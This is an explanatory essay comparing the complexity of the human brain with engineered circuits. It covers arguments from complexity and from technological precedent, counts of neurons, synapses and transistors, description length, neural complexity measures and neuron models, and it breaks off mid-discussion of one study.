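# Can Engineered Circuits Match the Complexity of the Human Brain? The Argument from Technological Precedent

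## The two arguments and what "matching the brain" means

People have long compared the human brain with the most advanced machine of their day, once the telephone switchboard and now the computer. Whether engineers could build a circuit that equals the brain is a question for neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. When it comes up in ordinary conversation, one person usually says that the brain is more complex than any circuit, so no circuit will ever match it. Another replies that people used to say similar things about flight, and engineers built aeroplanes anyway.

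Scientists have put both views in print. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, called the brain "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). The magazine added that no machine had ever measured up, which leaves open whether a future one could. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroengineer at Duke University, went further in an interview with Kathleen Miles about his 2015 book *The Relativistic Brain*. He said that emulating a brain in a computer is impossible because no algorithm can describe a "self-adapting complex system" like it.

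On the other side, Mind Matters (2022), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who expects that building human-level intelligence from scratch will be easier than understanding how the brain works, just as an aeroplane was easier to build than a mechanical bird. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents the dispute as two parallel dialogues. In the first, a character called Shorty says that large enough artificial neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units) will do what brains do. Longs objects that brains learn by a different rule, that cells other than neurons may matter, and that brains can reassign their parts after damage. In the second, the same pair argue about flying machines in the late 1800s, and Longs objects that birds flap, that tiny eddies around the feathers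 may matter, and that birds can regrow what they lose. The objections to flight were all reasonable, but none of them stopped the aeroplane. Kokotajlo is writing about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and he calls the case of flight weak evidence on that question.

### Neurons, synapses and transistors

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. It has a main body, branches called dendrites that mostly take signals in, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals out. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) explains in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that the cell keeps different concentrations of charged atoms on the two sides of its membrane, which produces a voltage across it. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike or action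 potential, travels down the axon.

The far end of the axon meets other cells at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike can release molecules called neurotransmitters, which cross a thin gap and push the next cell's voltage up or down. Modellers often represent the size of that push as a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with use, which is a large part of how brains learn. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine. A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists have had one since 1986 for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but nobody has one for a human.

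A transistor is an electronic switch in which a voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A handful of transistors make a logic gate, which takes ones and zeros as input and outputs a one or a zero. Large numbers of gates make circuits that store numbers and do arithmetic. People have long been tempted to equate neurons with such switches. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. The science historian Matthew Cobb called this picture "complete rubbish" when speaking to Quanta.

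Engineers often state a computer's speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers held in a form like scientific notation. The V100, a processor that cost about $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote, performs around 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Carlsmith applies the unit to brains without assuming that neurons do this kind of arithmetic. He asks how many operations a second would be enough for a computer to do the brain's tasks.

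### The arguments written out

The complexity argument has two premises.

1. The human brain exceeds all circuitry in complexity.
2. No circuitry can match a thing that exceeds all circuitry in complexity.
3. Therefore no circuitry can match the human brain.

The reply is the argument from precedent.

1. Engineers have matched many products of nature.
2. The human brain is a product of nature.
3. Therefore engineers can probably match the human brain.

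The complexity argument is deductive, so anyone who accepts both premises and keeps the meaning of the words fixed must accept the conclusion. The argument from precedent is inductive, which is why its conclusion includes the word "probably". Both of its premises could be true and the brain could still be the exception. Its strength depends on how many precedents there are and how closely they resemble the case of the brain.

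"All circuitry" could mean all the circuits that exist today. In that case the first premise may well be true, but the second is doubtful, because today's circuits don't limit what can be built later. Or it could mean every circuit that anyone could ever build. Then the second premise is nearly true by definition, at least if matching means equalling in complexity, but the first becomes a much stronger claim that examining present machines could not establish. Someone who defends the first premise with today's machines and then draws a conclusion about all future ones has changed the meaning of "all circuitry" partway through the argument.

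### Three senses of "match"

The word "match" is even more ambiguous. An artificial system matches the brain *in parts* if it has as many components and connections as the brain, regardless of what it does with them. People use this sense when they compare the number of neurons with the number of transistors. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes programs on large computer clusters that approach the scale of a human brain, using much simplified neurons, and treats them as feasibility tests. Such a test shows that the hardware can hold and update that many units, but not that the units together do anything a brain does.

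A system matches the brain *in ability* if it can do what the brain does, by whatever means. This is Carlsmith's sense. His sample tasks include reviewing a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* as well as an average referee would, within a week, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. He notes that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way.

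A system matches the brain *by emulation* if it reproduces the brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal steps at a stated level of detail. The level of detail is the smallest biological unit that the system represents, such as a whole cell, part of a cell or a molecule.

### Simulation and emulation

The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that makes one computer behave like another. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applies the term to brains. There, a simulation "mimics the outward results" of a system, while an emulation "mimics the internal causal dynamics" at some suitable level of description.

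They also give a strict version. Suppose a system has a state *x*(*t*), which changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and outputs *O*(*t*), which depend on the state through a function *g*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. It simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes models that have the right outputs only because somebody chose a clever *G*.

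Taken literally, the definition is too demanding for brains. Their activity is very likely chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. They also allow a choice in the level of detail. An emulator of an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and what the processor does with them, but it can ignore the currents in the wires. Sandberg and Bostrom adopt the working assumption that brains have a comparable level, below which a modeller can safely ignore the details, and say that experiments should test it.

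Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if somebody asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. The model can't do this because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

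The diary example concerns one particular person, but an emulation doesn't have to reproduce an individual. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that is generic to the species, with the full range of human behaviour and learning, from one that also keeps most of an individual's memories and skills. Simulating a person also differs from matching human ability. A program might imitate the diarist perfectly but be useless at mathematics, or solve every Putnam problem without sounding like anybody.

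### What each argument becomes

If "match" means having as many parts, the complexity argument leads to a prediction about manufacturing, that no circuit will ever have as many components and connections as a brain. We can settle that by counting, but it implies nothing about what machines can do. Under this meaning, the example of flight does not support the argument from technological precedent either, because the builders of aeroplanes never tried to equal a bird's number of feathers or muscle fibres.

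The complexity argument is most persuasive when applied to emulation. An emulation has to get the relevant internal steps right, and the more kinds of step there are, the more chances a modeller has to leave out one that matters. Aeroplanes are a poor answer to this, since they fly without reproducing a bird's internal steps. Tegmark's remark even supports the argument, because he thinks a mechanical bird would have been harder to build than an aeroplane.

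A better precedent for emulation would be another biological system whose internal workings scientists have already modelled. David Chalmers (2010) reasons in roughly this way in *The Singularity*. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of law-governed parts; that people will before long be able to emulate it; and that if they do, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level. He gives two reasons for the second premise: computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, and science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. Only the second reason is an argument from precedent, and its precedents are other organs and organisms. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside whether a system that matched the brain in any of these senses would be conscious.

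If "matching the brain" means matching its abilities, the complexity argument also has to assume that only something as complex as the brain can do what the brain does. Kokotajlo disputes this assumption. He argues that evolution produces intricate designs by default, even where a simple and wasteful one would serve human purposes just as well. A brain ten times larger with a simpler design would have used too much energy and made birth harder, so evolution had reason to pack the same abilities into a small and complicated organ. If he is right, the brain would look as complicated as it does whether or not there was an easy way to produce its abilities. This seems a good answer to an argument from complexity alone. It is a weaker answer to someone who can show that a particular feature of the brain is both necessary and hard to reproduce, and Kokotajlo accepts that such an argument could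 succeed.

The two people in the everyday dispute may therefore not disagree, if one is thinking of emulation and the other of ability. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told Quanta that people working on AI are not re-creating human biology but "discovering new routes to intelligence". Koch could accept that without changing his view of the brain's complexity. Nicolelis could not, because he also told Miles that a computer will never produce intuition, which is a claim about ability.

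### Three strengths of "cannot"

The word "cannot" is also used in two senses. Nicolelis means that emulation is impossible in principle, because if no algorithm describes the brain, faster computers and better microscopes will not help. Most of the evidence in the dispute supports the weaker claim that nobody can do it yet. Zanichelli and colleagues report, for example, that no method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Carlsmith grants that powerful enough computers could in principle do any cognitive task the brain does, but warns that the right software may be very hard to create. These obstacles are serious, but research sometimes removes obstacles of this kind.

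"Yet" can cover a very long time. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even if a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could compute everything the brain does, the computation might still need more time or memory than any real machine will ever have. They therefore list computability and practical tractability as separate assumptions, and a critic could grant one and deny the other. The optimists' "can" may also cover a long time. Chalmers stipulates that by "before long" he means within centuries.

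The argument from flight works best against people who conclude that engineered circuits will never match the brain because they haven't yet, since the same reasoning was wrong about aeroplanes. It is much weaker against Nicolelis, whose objection is about what algorithms can describe. If he is wrong, it is because his claims about computation and the brain are wrong, and the success of aeroplanes doesn't show that they are.

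Another claim is that matching the brain is not worth the resources it would take. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, tries to improve artificial networks by adding biological features. He told Quanta Magazine that researchers need to find a "sweet spot" where the added detail is useful. Too much detail uses up computing power and energy. Tegmark's preference for the aeroplane over the mechanical bird is a similar judgement about which is easier to build. So the absence of an emulated brain, even a century from now, could mean either that emulation is impossible or that engineers found an easier way to get the abilities they wanted.

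## What "more complex" means, and how brains and circuits compare

The complexity argument starts from the premise that the human brain is more complex than any circuitry. Checking this requires a measure of complexity, and scientists have several, which don't always rank a brain and a machine in the same order. The most familiar is the number of parts and connections. Others are based on the length of the shortest full description, how the parts share information, or the number of different kinds of parts.

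### Counting parts

Zanichelli and colleagues place about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that takes up only a tenth of its volume. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet, has about 16 billion. Synapses are much harder to count. The most precise estimate covers only the neocortex, which is most of the cortex, and puts its total at 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent. Estimates for the whole brain run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the neocortex estimate is right, the bottom of that range is too low, since the neocortex alone has more synapses than that.

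The largest chip is the WSE-3 Turbo, which has 4 trillion transistors according to Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026). Most manufacturers cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips, but Cerebras uses nearly the whole wafer for one chip that measures about 21 centimetres on a side. NVIDIA's Rubin, a more ordinary AI chip, has 336 billion transistors. Rubin therefore has about four times as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but even the WSE-3 Turbo has only about one-fortieth as many transistors as the neocortex has synapses.

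Large computers contain thousands of chips, though. NVIDIA sells a forty-rack system, the Vera Rubin POD, with 1.2 quadrillion transistors (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). That is more than the highest estimate for the number of synapses in the brain, and the count seems to leave out most of the memory. Each Rubin chip comes with memory containing another 2.5 trillion transistors, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. The system has 1,152 of these chips, so their memory alone would have about 2.9 quadrillion transistors.

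The biggest data centres are far larger than forty racks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the most powerful, with the computing performance of 1.475 million H100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that this figure measures peak performance, not the number of chips in the building. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so if the chips in Memphis get about as much performance out of each transistor, the site has very roughly 100 quadrillion, or a hundred times the top estimate for synapses. This estimate will soon be out of date, because Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

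Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate spiking neurons, allow a more direct comparison, and the machine does much worse on it. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, then the world's largest neuromorphic system, with 1,152 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. It supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel likened its neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain or the cortex of a capuchin monkey, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Intel unveils 1.15bn neuron neuromorphic system Hala Point*. That comparison makes the machine seem more brain-like than it is, because it ignores connections. Hala Point at full capacity has about 110 synapses per neuron, while the human neocortex averages about 10,000. It would take 75 Hala Points to match the number of neurons in the human brain, and almost 1,300 to match the number of synapses in the neocortex alone.

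### Why a transistor is not a synapse

Comparing transistors with synapses requires knowing how many transistors are equivalent to one synapse, and there is no agreed number. A transistor in a digital circuit works the same way however often it has been used, whereas a synapse changes with use. A synapse's response also depends on how active it was in the last fraction of a second, because a busy synapse can run low on neurotransmitter.

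Suppose a computer stores each synapse's strength as one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits. Ordinary computer memory uses one transistor and a tiny capacitor per bit, while the faster memory inside a processor usually uses six transistors. Storing the strength of one synapse therefore takes between 8 and 48 transistors, not counting the circuits that use it. At 48 transistors per synapse, the 1.2 quadrillion transistors in NVIDIA's forty racks could store the strengths of only 25 trillion synapses, fewer than the brain has.

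Other considerations favour circuits. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest. One arithmetic circuit can therefore process many synapses in turn, so only the synapses' stored strengths need their own transistors. The total computing speed a brain model needs depends on its level of detail. Storing the strengths takes memory, and PCIM News' *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025) found that memory chips had scaled faster than logic chips. One flash memory module from 2022 already had 5.3 trillion transistors, each storing three bits.

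A machine's memory capacity is therefore a better guide to how large a brain model it could hold than its transistor count, which is a poor guide on its own.

### Wiring

Brains and chips also differ in how many connections each part has. In a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, software detected 523 million synapses among an estimated 120,000 neurons, or about 4,400 per neuron. The human figure of 10,000 is less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a microscope study in which macaque neurons received two to five times fewer inputs than mouse neurons, which is hard to reconcile with a human average twice the mouse's. Still, the human figure would have to be too high by a factor of a thousand or more to be close to that of a logic gate, which typically takes two to four inputs and passes its output to a handful of other gates.

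Geometry explains part of the difference. A logic chip has a single layer of transistors with a dozen or so layers of wire above it, whereas axons and dendrites grow in every direction through solid tissue. Memory chips are less flat. The flash module above stacks 232 layers of cells on each piece of silicon, but the cells form a repeating grid with none of the brain's irregular long-distance links.

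Engineers get around this by sharing wires. When a neuron fires in a neuromorphic chip such as Intel's, the chip sends a short message with an address on it, and a shared network carries the message to the right place. An artificial neuron can have thousands of connections this way even though the chip has few wires. The drawback is that messages compete for those wires. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the rate at which data can move between chips now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processing power does. NVIDIA puts 5,000 copper cables, over two miles in total, in the back of one rack so that its 72 main chips can act as a single processor.

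### The length of a full description

Complexity can also mean the length of the shortest complete description of a thing. A wall of identical bricks has a short description because it only needs to specify one brick and a rule for repeating it. Mathematicians call the formal version Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a full specification of the object. No general method can compute it, but the length of any program that prints the specification is an upper bound.

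For a brain, the obvious description is a list of the wiring. Write down the neurons in order, and under each one the synapses it makes onto other cells. Each entry has to name the target neuron and give the strength of the connection. With *b* bits one can tell apart 2<sup>*b*</sup> things. Thirty-six bits cover about 69 billion neurons, which is too few, and 37 bits cover about 137 billion, which is enough. Adding 8 bits for the strength makes 45 bits per synapse. For the neocortical synapses the total is

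164 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 45 bits ≈ 7.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits ≈ 0.9 petabytes,

where a petabyte is a million gigabytes. If the whole brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, the list grows to about 5.6 petabytes.

This list is wasteful, because most connections are short. If the target were always among the million nearest neurons, 20 bits would be enough to name it, and the total would fall below 0.6 petabytes. The list is also incomplete. It leaves out which neurotransmitter each synapse uses, which receptors receive it and how ion channels are distributed over the cell, all of which Zanichelli and colleagues count among the features that determine how a neuron behaves. (The microscope images from which somebody would have to read the list are far larger than the list itself.)

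Storing 0.9 petabytes is not hard. The memory attached to the 1,152 main chips in NVIDIA's forty racks totals about a third of a petabyte, so three such systems could hold the whole list in working memory. About 460 of the flash modules from 2022 could also store it.

But a machine can store much more information than it takes to describe the machine. Cerebras's wafer has 4 trillion transistors arranged as 900,000 cores, and a description of one core covers much of what is needed to describe them all. A blank memory chip is even simpler to describe. Most of a computer's description is whatever people have put in its memory. An AI model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that act as connection strengths) takes up about a terabyte at 8 bits each, roughly a nine-hundredth of the brain's wiring list. Most of the brain's list, 37 bits in every 45, records which cell connects to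 which. The AI model's description needs almost none of that, because its units connect in a regular pattern that a few pages of code can specify.

### The genome

The human genome is more than a million times smaller than the list of neocortical connections. It has about 3.1 billion letters from an alphabet of four, so at 2 bits per letter it takes up about 0.8 gigabytes. Yet a fertilised egg with this genome grows into a person with a brain.

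Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). The genome is too small to list each connection, so it must contain rules for growing them, such as that cells of one type tend to connect to nearby cells of another. Zador pointed out that many animals can do a great deal soon after birth, before they have had much time to learn, so the rules must produce circuits that already work fairly well.

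Very small nervous systems have no such bottleneck. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* (2016) used a version of the *C. elegans* network with 275 neurons and 2,990 links. Storing each link takes 9 bits for its target and 8 for its strength, so the whole list takes about 6 kilobytes. The worm's genome has about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes, which is enough to store that list thousands of times.

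The usual objection to measuring the human brain's complexity by the 0.8 gigabytes in the genome is that a genome doesn't specify individual synapses the way a blueprint specifies each wall of a house. It also does nothing outside a living cell that already has the machinery to use it.

The objection has two parts. The first is that information gets into the brain from outside. A Portuguese speaker's synapses reflect years of hearing Portuguese, and none of that information was in the egg. The second is that the length of a description depends on who or what is reading it. In the mathematical theory, switching from one programming language to another changes the length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a program that translates between them. For the genome, the translator would be a program that works out how an egg's chemistry turns DNA into a body. Nobody knows how long that program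 would be, so nobody can say how long the brain's description would be with the translator included.

Zanichelli and colleagues note that genetically identical fruit flies have stable personalities. Some habitually turn left and others right, and the preference lasts for days. The genome does not determine which way a given fly will turn, yet both kinds of fly function. This suggests that much of what distinguishes one animal's wiring from another's isn't needed for an animal to work.

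The genome argument applies differently to the two aims that Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished, emulating a particular person and emulating a generic human. A particular person's brain contains a lifetime of information from outside the genome, and its shortest description could be anywhere between a gigabyte and a petabyte. A generic brain with normal human abilities might have a much shorter description, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reproduce those abilities rather than a particular person. At present, though, the only way to produce a brain from a human genome is through biological development.

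### Specialisation and integration

By description length, a petabyte of coin tosses is more complex than the brain's wiring list, because it almost certainly has no description shorter than itself. But few people would call it complex in the sense they mean when they talk about brains.

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure that avoids this in *A measure for brain complexity* (1994). Areas of the cortex specialise, but they also work together when an animal perceives or acts. Their measure, neural complexity, is supposed to be high when specialisation and integration occur together and low when either occurs alone.

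It relies on two ideas from information theory. The entropy *H* of a set of units is the uncertainty about what state they are in, measured in bits. One unit that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, two independent units of that kind have 2 bits, and two that always agree have only 1 bit between them. The mutual information between two sets is how much an observer learns about one by looking at the other:

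*MI*(*A*; *B*) = *H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*) − *H*(*A*, *B*)

Now take a system *X* of *n* units. Pick a subset *S* of *k* units and compute the mutual information between *S* and all the remaining units. Average over every subset of that size, repeat for each size up to half the system, and add up the averages:

*C*<sub>N</sub>(*X*) = Σ ⟨*MI*(*S*; *X* − *S*)⟩<sub>*k*</sub>, for *k* = 1 to *n*/2

Four units, each on half the time, illustrate the measure. If they are independent, no subset carries information about the others, so the total is 0. If all four are always in the same state, any subset determines the rest, but they share only 1 bit of information. The average is therefore 1 bit for single units and 1 bit for pairs, for a total of 2 bits.

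Suppose instead that B copies A and D copies C, with no link between the two pairs. Each unit's match is among the other three, so the average for single units is again 1 bit. Of the six ways to choose two units, choosing A and B, or C and D, gives 0, since neither pair carries information about the other. The other four choices separate each unit from its match and give 2 bits each. The average for two units is 8/6, or 1.33, and the total is 2.33.

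The score rises further if D is on exactly when A and C differ. C and D together then determine A, so even the halves A–B and C–D share 1 bit.

| Four on/off units | Average for single units | Average for pairs | Neural complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All identical | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two copied pairs | 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| B copies A; D is on when A and C differ | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

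Tononi, Sporns and Edelman reported in 1994 that the measure is low for completely dependent parts, but a score of 2 for four identical units doesn't look low. Larger systems fit their description better. A hundred identical units score 50, while fifty copied pairs score about 854, and no system of a hundred on/off units can exceed 1,275. The score for the pairs raises another doubt, however, because fifty pairs of switches with no connections between pairs are a very simple machine, and they get two-thirds of the maximum.

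*Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain* criticises neural complexity for a different reason. In its network models, neural complexity kept rising as the connections got stronger, and it peaked when all the units were synchronised, a case the measure was supposed to score low. This is probably because on/off units can share at most 1 bit, whereas units with continuously varying activity share more and more information as they become alike. The 2016 paper instead bases its measure on how widely the correlations between pairs of units are spread. By that measure, the most complex networks, like brains, have specialised modules joined through a "rich club" of hubs, which are well-connected nodes that also connect to one another. When Tononi and Sporns started from random networks and kept the rewirings that raised neural complexity, they got modules but no hubs.

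No one has computed either measure for a human brain at the level of neurons. The 2016 paper divided the human cortex into 76 regions. Even 76 units have more than 10<sup>22</sup> subsets, so researchers rely on approximations, and no instrument can record all the neurons a finer calculation would need. Scores from different papers also aren't directly comparable. For example, *A probabilistic study of neural complexity* (2009) defines the quantity as an average over subsets, which puts it on a different scale.

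A more basic problem with machines is that neural complexity describes activity, and a computer's activity depends on its program. *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity* (2010) defines the measure for activity whose statistics stay the same over time, which is a poor fit for a computer that switches between jobs. If no unit ever changes state, every mutual information is zero, as *Approximate maximizers of intricacy functionals* (2009) points out, so a frozen chip scores 0 however many transistors it has. Researchers also have to decide whether the units are the transistors or the things the program represents. The high scores in the 1994 paper came from simulated cortical areas running on a computer, so circuitry can at least produce activity that scores well.

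### Kinds of part

The brain has a much wider variety of parts than engineered circuits do. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted cells from across the adult human brain by which genes were active in them and found 461 clusters, or 3,313 when they sorted the same data more finely. Zanichelli and colleagues write that an emulation might need more than neurons and ordinary synapses, including glia (the brain's other main class of cells), hormones, neuropeptides (small proteins that alter how neurons respond), and gap junctions, through which current passes directly from one cell to the next.

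Digital chips consist almost entirely of two kinds of transistor, and NVIDIA builds its forty racks around seven kinds of chip. Engineers want this uniformity. For example, Cerebras can sell a chip the size of a wafer because it includes spare cores. The chip shuts down faulty cores and routes around them, which works only if other cores can do the same job.

The exact numbers depend on how finely one sorts the parts, as the two figures from Siletti's data show. An engineer could raise the count for chips by treating every size of transistor as a separate kind, but it would take a lot of such splitting for chips to overtake the brain. The implications of the brain's lead are less clear, because a computer can represent many kinds of part with one kind of hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of rat cortex with cells of 60 different shapes, and the supercomputer that ran it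 did not need a different kind of processor for each shape.

### Which versions of the claim are true

"The brain is more complex than any circuit" can therefore mean several things, and whether it is true as of late 2026 depends on which one is meant.

| Version of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The brain has more neurons than any chip has transistors | False |
| The brain has more synapses than any single chip has transistors | True, by a factor of about 40 for the neocortex alone |
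| The brain has more synapses than any computer has transistors | False |
| Each neuron has more direct connections than a logic gate | True, by a factor of a thousand or so |
| The brain's wiring list is longer than a trillion-parameter AI model | True, by a factor of about 900 |
| The brain's wiring list is too long for a computer to store | False |
| The shortest recipe for growing a brain is longer than any program | Undefined until someone specifies what reads the recipe |
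| The brain has higher neural complexity than any circuit | Undefined for a circuit without a program, and unmeasured for a whole brain |
| The brain has more kinds of part than a digital computer | True on any ordinary way of sorting them |

Koch's description of the brain as the most complex "piece of active matter" may hold up better than the bare claim about circuits, if "piece" means a single compact object. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms. One of NVIDIA's main racks weighs about as much as a pickup truck, and even counting the transistors in memory, it takes five such racks to exceed the highest estimate of the number of synapses in a brain.

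The true versions all compare the brain with machines that exist now, and engineers have closed gaps like some of these before. Transistor counts have historically doubled about every two years. At that rate, a single chip would pass 164 trillion transistors in about eleven years, though the rate may not hold. The gaps in direct wiring and variety of parts could last much longer, because chip designers have little reason to close them. These two gaps would prevent a machine from matching the brain's abilities only if those abilities depend on direct wiring or varied parts.

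## How much biological detail a copy would need

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a modeller can safely ignore the brain's details below some level, but nobody knows where that level is, if it exists. The difficulty of emulating a brain depends mostly on where it lies. The largest computers already do enough arithmetic for a model of whole cells, but no foreseeable computer could do enough for one that has to follow single molecules.

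Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "scale separation" for the condition that lets a modeller ignore detail below some level. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and fades without following each atom, because the atoms and the beam change on very different scales. To predict the large movements of a turbulent fluid, however, they must simulate the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain, like turbulence, has no level at which the finer detail can be ignored.

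### From point neurons to molecules

The simplest spiking model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, which means that it treats the cell as one unit with no shape. Its voltage *u* follows the equation

*τ* d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*<sub>rest</sub>) + *R I*(*t*)

where *I*(*t*) is the incoming current, *R* is the resistance of the membrane, *u*<sub>rest</sub> is the voltage at rest, and *τ* sets how fast charge leaks away. When *u* reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. If *τ* is 20 milliseconds, a small push loses about 63 per cent of its effect in 20 milliseconds, so two inputs that arrive 5 milliseconds apart add up much better than two that arrive 50 milliseconds apart. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. A step that took four operations would give the low figure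 with steps of 1 millisecond and the high figure with steps of 0.1.

Real neurons can fire in bursts or slow down under steady input, which the basic integrate-and-fire model can't reproduce. Eugene Izhikevich added a second variable that represents the cell's recovery. By his own count in 2004, the basic model reproduces 3 of the firing features seen in real neurons and takes 5 operations per millisecond, while his reproduces 21 and takes 13.

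The Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, from 1952, produces spikes from the behaviour of ion channels instead of from a rule about thresholds:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*<sub>Na</sub>*m*<sup>3</sup>*h*(*V* − *E*<sub>Na</sub>) − *g*<sub>K</sub>*n*<sup>4</sup>(*V* − *E*<sub>K</sub>) − *g*<sub>L</sub>(*V* − *E*<sub>L</sub>)

Here *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and the last three terms are the sodium, potassium and general leak currents. Each *g* is the maximum conductance for its current, and each *E* is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, so the model takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond. Izhikevich's model has about as many firing features and uses roughly a hundredth of the operations, but it doesn't represent potassium channels, so a researcher couldn't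 use it directly to predict the effect of a drug that blocks them.

All these models give the whole cell one voltage. In a real neuron, the voltage at the tip of a dendrite can differ from that in the cell body. A multi-compartment neuron divides the cell into connected segments, each with its own voltage and often its own Hodgkin-Huxley channels. Current flows between neighbouring segments in proportion to the difference in their voltages. The model can then include spikes that start in a dendrite and never leave it. The amount of computation rises roughly with the number of segments, so five segments take about 6,000 operations per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues note that two to five segments may be enough in many situations, although some models use thousands. Sandberg and Bostrom allow about 10,000 segments per neuron, or one for each synapse.

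The shape of neurons may also matter because it strongly constrains how they connect, as Michael Reimann of the Open Brain Institute in Lausanne explains in The Transmitter's *The structure-function relationship in cortical networks* (2026). This mainly matters to people who want to generate a typical brain from rules, since somebody copying a particular brain from a scan would get the wiring directly.

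Molecular dynamics, the finest level of simulation, tracks individual atoms. It usually covers picoseconds to nanoseconds (trillionths to billionths of a second), or a few microseconds on the best hardware, but an ion channel often takes milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is unrealistic to emulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect the method to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

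Models of synapses vary just as widely. In the simplest, a spike adds the synaptic weight to the next cell's input. A more realistic model makes the effect rise and then fade. The Tsodyks-Markram model adds fatigue by giving each synapse a pool of resources. Each spike uses a fraction of what is left, and the pool refills over time. If that fraction is half and a second spike arrives before any refilling, it has half the effect of the first. The most detailed models track the states of the receptors and the spread of neurotransmitter across the gap, which usually takes too much computation for a whole network.

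### One neuron as a deep network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much is lost by treating a neuron as a point. They used a detailed multi-compartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large cortical neuron with long dendrites. They sent random spike patterns into the model's synapses and recorded the voltage in its cell body and when it fired. Then they trained artificial networks of different sizes to predict both from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond.

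A network needed seven layers of 128 channels each to do this accurately. It accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage. Given one random millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated the one with the spike as more likely to contain a spike 99.1 per cent of the time. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the team's research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. By contrast, in an early version of *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, the team matched an integrate-and-fire neuron with a single artificial unit.

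Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. These respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, but they pass much current only if the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

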